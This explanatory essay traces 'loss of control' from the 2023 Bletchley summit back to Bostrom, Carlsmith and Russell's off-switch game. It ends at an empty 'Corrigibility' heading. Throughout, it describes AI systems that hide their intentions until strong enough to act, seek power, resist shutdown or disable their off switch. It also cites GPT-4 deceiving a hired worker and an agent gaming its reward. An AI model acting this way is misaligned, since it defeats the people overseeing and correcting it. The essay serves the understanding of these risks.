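# Loss of Control as a Risk Category at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

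## The Bletchley summit and its two categories of risk

On 25 September 2023 the British government published *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a short guide to the international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that it would host that November. In it, the government named two categories of risk that the meeting would focus on. One was misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, such as in a biological or cyber-attack. The other was "loss of control", which in its broadest sense means the risk that people become unable to direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems.

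Governments already know how to discuss misuse. An international treaty bans biological weapons, for example, and Michael Frank, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that countries should find it reasonably easy to agree on measures against them. By contrast, loss of control was mainly the concern of a small number of philosophers and computer scientists before 2023, many of them in Oxford and Berkeley, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people. In 2023 it reached the agenda of the Bletchley summit, which the United States and China both attended, and it has since appeared in scientific reports, industry codes and laws.

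### The meeting

On 24 August 2023, the UK government named Bletchley Park as the venue, the Buckinghamshire estate where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers worked during the Second World War (*UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November*, 2023). The summit ran on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, guests would consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and discuss how countries could reduce them together.

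The government had set five objectives for the summit on 4 September. It wanted the guests to reach a shared understanding of the risks and the need for action, agree on how to work together afterwards, discuss what safety measures individual organisations should take, and look for areas of joint research, such as how to test what a model can do. It also wanted to show how safe development would let AI do good around the world. The objectives did not specify any particular risk, and the two categories came three weeks later.

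The organisers wanted a small meeting. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, wrote on social media that there would be around 100 attendees, split roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later put attendance at approximately 150 representatives. It gives no breakdown, so the two figures may differ only because they count participants differently.

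On the eve of the summit, the UK government released its guest list, *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023). It has 27 governments besides the British one, 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations, including the United Nations and the European Commission. Frank counted nine countries at the summit, including China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, that belonged to none of three existing bodies in which governments discussed AI: the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI. He also reported that most of the civil society organisations that had come for the summit were not on the guest list, so they met at the British Library instead.

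The first day consisted mostly of roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) lists four on risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in what AI can do, loss of control, and the effects of using AI throughout society. Misuse and loss of control, the two categories from September, were therefore only two of the four risk topics. Four other roundtables covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts separately.

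Besides agreeing a declaration on the first day, the countries backed a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI and its risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain gave details of its new AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met to discuss the testing of new models. China was not part of this meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the outcome.

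### The texts and who had to agree to them

The idea of losing control of AI appeared in six texts in less than six weeks. They are not equally strong evidence of what governments believed, because only the Bletchley Declaration needed the consent of other countries.

- 25 September: the introduction to the summit, or scope paper. The British government wrote it and needed nobody else's agreement. It updated the page until 31 October, but the log of changes in the UK government's publication record for *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) covers only the date of a public question session, a summary of consultations and the list of guests.
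- 16 October: the draft communiqué, an early version of the declaration. British officials circulated it to attendees, and two Bloomberg reporters saw a copy. Three days later Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable…*, quoted parts of it. They reported that the text could still change and that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. It is therefore evidence of what Britain was proposing at that point. It cannot show what anyone else had accepted.
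- 25 October: the discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023). The government published it to inform the guests and stated that it was not government policy. Eight experts, including Bengio, commented on it, and the government added that it did not represent their views either. Nobody had to agree to it in any formal sense.
- 1 November: the Bletchley Declaration, which the host published as the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it, and the wording on control differs from that of the draft. Ministers later told Parliament, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that 28 governments had signed, a count that leaves out the EU. The signatories also differ a little from the guest list: Chile is among them though the list omits it,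 and New Zealand, which is on the list, joined only in October 2024. A writer for Fortune (2023) thought the text mostly a good snapshot of how these governments then understood AI's promises and risks.
- 1 November: the roundtable summaries, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023). Britain published them as Chair of the summit and expressly not as its own policy. The points come from discussion with the chair of each table; for loss of control that was Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. No point carries the name of the participant who made it, and the other people at the table did not sign anything.
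- 2 November: the Chair's Summary. Britain issued this statement alone, in its role as Chair, to reflect the discussions and to set out priorities of its own. It is a separate document from the statement on testing of the same day.

### The concepts

The UK government wanted the summit to discuss "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), the web version of the government's scope paper, uses the term for general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. In autumn 2023 these were chiefly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which developers train to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text and then train further to behave as users expect. The government also wanted to cover narrow systems, which do one kind of task, as a chess program does, if they had dangerous abilities,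 for example in bioengineering. Because the definition depends on the best models of the day, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 can drop out of the category once better models arrive.

In misuse, the harm comes from a person's intentions, and the AI may work perfectly, as when someone asks for help with an attack and gets it. The government's discussion paper defined alignment, which concerns a different kind of failure, as the process of bringing an AI system's goals and behaviour into line with human values and intentions. Many people use the word for the result of that process, a match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and call the lack of such a match misalignment. Misalignment need not be dramatic. The government's examples included recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, and it also treated biased output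 as a kind of alignment problem, since the developers had not intended it.

Loss of control can be passive or active. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of the study that the summit commissioned from Bengio, uses these names, but the government had already described both forms in the discussion paper. The passive form begins when people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do or because they trust the results, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes it. Suppose a shopkeeper lets a program decide what to order. It does the job well, so when the buyer retires nobody replaces her, and the suppliers move to automatic contracts. Five years later the shopkeeper dislikes what is on the shelves. The program has never resisted him, but nobody left in the business knows how to order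 by hand.

In the active form of loss of control, an AI system acts in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. A human parallel is an assistant who hears that his employer plans to take a project away from him. He changes the passwords, copies the files to his own account and tells her that everything is on schedule. Within days, she can no longer stop him. In 2023, experts disagreed about whether an AI system would ever do anything comparable, and why.

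The two forms can reinforce each other. A system that already runs the ordering has less to overcome if it starts to work against the shopkeeper. Loss of control also overlaps somewhat with misuse, because a person might deliberately build a system to escape oversight. Some work, including *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, therefore covers only cases that no human intended.

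The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, defined an older term, superintelligence, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect that greatly surpasses the cleverest people at almost everything, from dealing with others and judging wisely to coming up with new ideas in science. This is a far higher bar than the one for frontier AI. A chess program that beats every human player does not meet it, and neither did the language models of 2023, which often failed at tasks that needed a long series of steps. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would be made of.

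Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade, Bostrom's own example, would not meet this definition because humanity could eventually recover, horrible as the empire would be. An empire of that kind that nobody could ever bring down might qualify, even if humanity survived. Existential risk is therefore broader than extinction risk, although the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, conceded that "extinction risk" is the clearer phrase for outsiders. Others used "existential" more loosely. On the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his healthcare plan is not existential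 for him.

Loss of control does not by itself involve superintelligence or existential risk, Bostrom's two terms. The shopkeeper has lost control of his ordering to a program of ordinary ability, and the worst he faces is bankruptcy. For loss of control to become an existential risk, the systems would have to hold or gain power over things that matter to everyone, and people would have to be permanently unable to take it back. Bostrom expected this because of superintelligence.

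## The Oxford argument that a superintelligent machine would escape control

The expectation that machines would take over is older than Bostrom's work. Alan Turing voiced it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) reasoned that thinking machines would soon surpass human ability, since they would not die and could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a Victorian satire whose characters have destroyed their machines for fear of being supplanted. Turing made the point only briefly, was thinking mainly of intellectuals who would fear for their jobs, and gave no reason why machines would take control beyond their being cleverer than people.

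I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, explained how the gap in ability might open. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined each machine designing a better one until people had handed over every problem in science and technology. He thought this could end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Three years later, Good (1962) proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

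His best-known statement came a few years later. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, writers who quote this passage almost always omit the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, finds only a hint of the risks in the proviso. That seems right, because Good made control a condition without explaining why a machine might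 fail to meet it.

### Intelligence and goals

As director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom tried to explain why a superintelligent machine would escape control. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that a machine could be highly intelligent without having good goals, and that machines with very different goals would seek the same kinds of power. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added that a machine might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them, and asked what people could do about it.

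Bostrom named his claim about goals the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. It holds that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thought a superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi was possible, and would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

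One example from the book illustrates the whole argument. Developers give an AI system the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy", by which they mean helpful answers, a pleasant manner and healthy profits. As the system becomes more intelligent, it may come to understand exactly what they meant. According to the orthogonality thesis, this understanding does not by itself change the goal. If the goal covers any way of making the sponsor happy, it still does when the system is much more intelligent.

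Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who grasps them, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. We might call this man irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), writing that a chess program that aims to lose does not start trying to win as it gets cleverer.

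Carlsmith also passed on David Chalmers's observation that the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. In practice, intelligent systems might still tend towards certain goals, and Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a machine any particular goal. The orthogonality thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence, the idea that intelligence alone will make machines good, but it does not show that any real system will have bad goals.

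A more basic objection is that AI systems will not have goals at all. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that AI models, even superintelligent ones, are tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, and that any purposes they appear to have came from their developers. Yet it accepts that developers can specify a task badly. It describes a system that learned to go round in circles collecting points in a racing game instead of winning the race, and a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) for it. Bostrom's argument needs little more than this, because he did not claim that machines would invent their own purposes. The sponsor's system is dangerous because it does exactly what its developers told it to do.

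A better version of the objection is that future systems may have goals but not stable ones. Human goals drift, and Bostrom gave the example of people who decide to have a child, expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. He also listed situations in which an artificial agent would have reason to rewrite its final goals, such as to become a trustworthy partner in a deal or because a complicated goal takes up too much storage. But he mostly treated these as special cases, because an agent that changes its goals will usually do less to achieve its current ones.

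Carlsmith's version requires only that a system make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by a model of the world. He tried to avoid assuming that the system maximises one fixed quantity. A system could meet his description in some situations and not in others. If collections of specialised systems turn out to handle most tasks, there may be little reason to build planners of this kind, and this was the main reason he gave only an 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build them. He treats it as an open question whether future systems will pursue objectives, whereas the sponsor example takes it for granted.

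### Why different goals would lead to the same means

Bostrom's next claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had written about the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems. Omohundro (2008) argued that if people tried to stop an intelligent system from improving itself by locking up its hardware and hiding its code, it would treat these obstacles as further problems to solve on the way to its goals. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, but most of them have good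 reasons to do it.

All five goals apply to the sponsor's system, even though nobody programmed it to value survival or wealth. If its engineers switch it off tomorrow, it cannot make the sponsor happy next year. If they rewrite its goal, it will work towards something else. Greater intelligence and better technology would let it find and use more effective ways of pleasing the sponsor, and money would help with nearly all of them.

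The thesis also applies to goals that look modest. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing to get more resources, it has no reason to stop. Bostrom acknowledged that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that faces rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to get resources easily.

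It is close to a truism that money and survival would be useful to the sponsor's system, but the thesis also predicts that the system will therefore pursue them, which could be false. Carlsmith accepted this and called instrumental convergence an empirical claim. He described an AI system that controls an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power only to town A in certain storms, when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could be very harmful, but the system might never consider plans that involve hacking into more computers or stopping its operators from replacing it, which would make it much less dangerous. Such a system is possible in principle, and the question is how often training would produce one.

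Critics often point out that most people do not try to take over the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker has remarked that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith replied that people hold back because of their circumstances. They have roughly the same abilities as those around them, laws and social pressure restrain them, and they have ethical objections to many ways of getting power. Few people found billion-dollar companies, because the effort rarely pays, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it also supports the critics a little because, as Carlsmith acknowledged, developers might be able to arrange circumstances that restrain machines in the same way.

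Carlsmith also had some experimental evidence. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the doorways, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Both teams had learned to compete for resources that they were not rewarded for holding. But the game was simple, and Carlsmith was unsure how much the agents planned. The trainers also weren't trying to discourage this behaviour, and they seem to have been testing whether agents would learn to use tools.

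Developers of powerful systems would presumably try very hard to discourage power-seeking, and training might produce systems that never consider it, much as most people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously but thought it would be delicate to achieve. People lose little by never thinking about murder because it seldom serves their purposes, whereas a capable planner with faulty objectives would have to keep overlooking options that it could recognise and that would help it. The thesis gives a good reason to watch for power-seeking, but how much to expect depends on training methods that nobody could study directly in 2012.

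### Why good behaviour might not be reassuring

Bostrom used a scenario he called the treacherous turn to explain why people might fail to notice and correct a system that sought power. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes it at length. In the early years of automation, a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic and a military drone kills civilians. Engineers build smarter systems and the accidents become rarer, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then a group of researchers develops a general machine intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates it from the outside world. Its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. Eventually they let it out, and it turns on them.

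The sponsor's system could follow the same path. While it is weak, it can best make the sponsor happy by being useful and charming, as the developers wanted. At some point it becomes clever enough to recognise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better and more reliably. If nobody can stop it by then, it implants them. Otherwise, it has reason to hide the idea and remain charming until nobody can. In both cases, the developers' tests show no problem before it acts.

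Bostrom warned against reading this too narrowly, since a system might not care about its own survival. It might malfunction in some reassuring way and then let the developers terminate it, so that they put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety in this scenario, because a safe system and one waiting to turn on its developers would pass the same tests. It is therefore hard to say what observation would convince someone who expects a treacherous turn that a system is safe. Carlsmith made the idea easier to assess by asking what such deception would require. The system would have to care about outcomes far enough ahead for deployment to matter to it, gain enough from deployment, and fool developers who were probably looking for this kind of deception. He thought it possible but "a fairly specific behavior".

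Carlsmith also expected warnings, since some systems would presumably seek power too early or too clumsily. People would react by recalling products, passing laws or signing agreements. He compared this to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after a few prominent accidents. These responses could still fail if capabilities grew too fast for people to learn from mistakes, or if safe systems were more expensive than risky ones and less cautious companies pulled ahead. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single machine that strikes without warning, which makes it easier to defend than Bostrom's on this point.

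### The control problem

Bostrom calls the resulting task the control problem. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on his book, explains how he split it in two. The first part is the principal-agent problem, familiar from economics, in which a project's sponsor wants the people it employs to carry out its wishes. The second, which is new, is getting the machine to carry out the developers' wishes. Employers can watch how their staff behave over time, but the treacherous turn means that developers cannot rely on watching the machine.

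Bostrom sorted the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control methods limit what a system can do, and he discussed these four in particular:

- **Boxing** cuts the system off from the outside world as far as possible. The sponsor's system has to be able to communicate with someone, though, or it is useless.
- **Incentive methods** make cooperation pay. Developers might give the system rewards that lose their value quickly with time, for example, so that a long-term plot is not worth the risk of discovery.
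- **Stunting** limits the system's abilities or information. A version that is too dull to think of the electrodes may also be too dull to make any money, and a clever one might work out a great deal from very little data.
- **Tripwires** are tests that the system does not know about. If it starts reading about brain surgery for no good reason, the developers shut it down.

Motivation selection methods shape the system's goals. Developers could write down the right goals or rules directly, which in the example would mean finding a description of the sponsor's happiness that excludes the electrodes and any shortcuts the developers have not thought of. They could also give the system only modest ambitions, have it work out what people would want on reflection, or start from a mind that already has decent motives and make it more intelligent.

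These methods need to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent. In a summary of Bostrom's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the legal scholar John Danaher explained that after that point, the system's advantage over people may be so great that nobody can restrain it. According to the reading group's notes, limiting capabilities mostly delays the problem, because a less careful developer may build an unrestricted system in the meantime. The notes also suggest that this may be too gloomy, since a restricted system could help people reach a safer position.

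Early reviewers thought Bostrom overstated the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent machine. Brian Clegg, who mostly liked the book, wondered why people could not just pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly regarded control as an engineering problem. He expected developers to keep changing the algorithms whenever AI systems made decisions people disliked, and he could not see why anyone would build a system that nobody could alter.

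These objections are sensible if a machine misbehaves openly. They are weaker if it gives nobody a reason to switch it off until it is too late. Carlsmith also mentioned the possibility of a system with so many backup copies that deleting them all would mean shutting down the internet. Whether a machine would let people switch it off became a research question, which computer scientists at Berkeley later modelled as a game.

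The economist Robin Hanson questioned the emphasis on motives. He argued that people trust their neighbours because they all live under the same institutions, not because they have checked that they share the same values. He therefore cared more about whether AI systems keep the peace with each other and with people through those institutions than about their motives. This would mainly help in a world of many systems with comparable power, whereas Bostrom was more worried about a single system with no equals.

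### What the argument claims, and how likely Carlsmith thought it

Bostrom was concerned about an existential catastrophe, which would be far more serious than an accident. *Superintelligence* compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Carlsmith contrasted such a catastrophe with accidents like plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. These can be terrible, but radioactive fallout does not try to avoid being cleaned up. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, and if it won, they might never regain control. However, he thought the comparison with other species was weak as a proof. Chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and people, unlike the ancestors of gorillas, get to design their potential successors.

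The argument's severe conclusion depends on several things being true together. People must build systems that plan and are capable enough to matter. Those systems must have faulty objectives that lead them to seek power, and people must be unable to correct them in time. The loss of control must also be permanent and bad. An intelligence explosion would increase the danger by leaving less time to react, but Carlsmith did not think the argument depended on one.

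The phrase "loss of control" has since come to cover much more than this scenario. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that some researchers use it for the sudden escape of a superintelligence from a laboratory, others for a gradual loss of human influence, and others for failures of present-day systems. They proposed using methods from safety engineering to analyse such failures. They left open whether this would work for superintelligence, and said there could be no evidence on that yet.

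Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises so that people could disagree with one at a time. He gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The argument covers what would happen by 2070 and concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems would also have to make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. The last column of the table gives the running product of the probabilities.

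| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
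| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. Most of the doubt is about whether safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe, which he found especially difficult to judge, and whether a disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power. He thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, was still very far from the disempowerment of everyone.

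In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises in the report. Modest increases could account for the change. If each of the first five probabilities goes up by ten percentage points, the product rises from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith acknowledged that such numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

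He also discussed whether multiplying premises is misleading. People who estimate a later premise may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones have come true. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, we would have learned that controlling them is harder than we thought, so we should consider the next step more likely too. Adding premises also tends to lower the result, because people rarely assign a probability close to 100%. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, even if the extra four only split the same steps into smaller ones. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of a strong incentive.

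He replied that a shorter argument has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he restated his own argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The match is weak evidence for the estimate because, as he acknowledged, he had deliberately made the numbers in the different versions consistent. Multiplying the probabilities helps show where two people disagree, but it gives little reason to trust the total.

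Other estimates differ by more than the arithmetic could explain. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. His estimate covers a longer period and more kinds of failure than Carlsmith's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and its research leaders put the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response. Carlsmith's method would give a figure that high only if one were almost certain of every premise.

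Brookings, by contrast, called the prospect of superintelligence remote in July 2025 because the AI agents of the time were nowhere near doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. Later models have made that description out of date. The objection also applies mainly to the first premise, that such systems become possible at all, and does not affect the rest of the argument if that premise is true. Brookings accepted this, warning that it would be extremely risky to develop superintelligent systems before researchers had made progress on alignment.

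The numbers are judgements, so the premises need separate evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as a series of claims to examine separately. These include the claims that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and can tell training from real use, that capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that they will seek power to achieve those goals.

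## Berkeley's accounts of how control is lost

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems having faulty objectives, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had explained decades earlier how an obedient machine could end up with a faulty objective. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He compared the danger to tales in which magic grants a wish exactly as worded. He also worried that a machine might finish its work before its slower human operators understood what it was doing.

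Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, built *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) around this warning. He blamed his own field for defining its task as making machines that optimise an objective, while leaving someone else to supply the right one. That works for chess, where the objective is to win, but not for the world at large, because nobody can list everything they care about. In one of Russell's examples, governments ask a powerful system for a quick way to make the oceans less acidic but don't mention oxygen, and the chemical reaction it chooses uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

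A more capable machine would make this worse, since it would pursue the wrong objective more thoroughly and have more ways to stop people from correcting it. Bostrom had argued that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to resist correction. Russell agreed but thought the mistake was to give machines a fixed objective at all. He proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Three years before the book came out, he and his colleagues had worked out whether a machine of this kind would let people switch it off.

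### The off-switch game

In a 1951 BBC radio lecture, Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. By 2015 researchers were arguing about whether a machine would let people turn it off. Some saw no reason for it to resist unless somebody had programmed it to protect itself. Russell replied that a machine told to fetch the coffee would have a reason, because you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned the disagreement into a small mathematical model.

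Suppose the shopkeeper's ordering program plans to drop his cheese supplier for a cheaper one. The program aims to do what is best for him, but it does not know how he feels about the supplier. There is a 60% chance that he would be glad of the saving, which makes the plan worth +10 to him. There is a 40% chance that the supplier is an old friend, which makes it worth -20. Call the plan's worth U. The program has three options:

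- **Act without asking**, for example by disabling its off switch. On average this is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Announce the plan and wait.** The shopkeeper knows how he feels, so he allows a plan worth +10 and switches the program off if the plan is worth -20. On average this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is always at least as good as the other options. A rational human turns every possible U into the larger of U and 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the program's probabilities for U. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U], the value of acting, and 0. It is strictly larger than both whenever the program assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

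Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to a theorem that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is whether the shopkeeper reaches for the switch. The program needs no habit of obedience to leave the switch alone, because his choice is evidence of what he wants, whereas a power cut would not be. If he pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of -2, or -1, and the program would do better to turn itself off.

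### When the program is too sure, or the human is wrong

Waiting becomes less attractive as the program grows more confident that the plan is good. In the table, the values stay at +10 and -20 and only the probability changes. The last column shows how often the shopkeeper can give the wrong answer before waiting stops being the best option.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting over the next best option | Errors the program will tolerate |
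|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | -2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row the program is certain that the shopkeeper will approve, so it gains nothing by asking. If he might make any mistake, it does better to disable the switch. This program is the old machine with a fixed objective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it keeps its switch only if the human is perfectly rational.

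A program is sometimes right to ignore a human. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a program that underestimates an adult will wrongly ignore him too. Suppose it is 99% sure that the shopkeeper would like the new supplier and believes that he gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Waiting for his answer is then worth about 9.4 and acting without it 9.7, so the program acts. If his current supplier is in fact a friend, and he would never have answered wrongly, he loses 20 because the program misjudged him, even though it had the right aim.

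In the paper's own, slightly more lenient model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows a plan is 1/(1 + e^(-U/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 10, the shopkeeper would block the good plan about 27% of the time and allow the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.4 to the program that is 60% confident, and is still its best option. For the program that is 99% confident, waiting is worth 7.2 and acting is worth 9.7.

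If the program's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] - |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the plan, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the plan gets better. C is the event that she overrules the program's best guess. The gain grows with the program's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what is good for her. It shrinks when the program rates the plan as very good or very bad and is likely to be overruled.

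*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the bell curve and the particular model of error as unrealistic. It covers any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it.

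These results are limited to the original game, which has a single decision. In that game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether she switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that with other sources of information, a robot might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. This complicates Russell's proposal, in which machines learn from everything people do. A program that has watched a shopkeeper for ten years might have little reason left to ask him anything. That is harmless if the program has learned correctly, but people want an off switch for the cases where it has not.

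The game also assumes that somebody has built a machine that aims at what is good for the human. Bostrom had listed something similar among his ways of shaping a machine's motives, and described it as hard to achieve. The mathematics gives a good reason to want such a machine but does not show how to make one.

### Corrigibility

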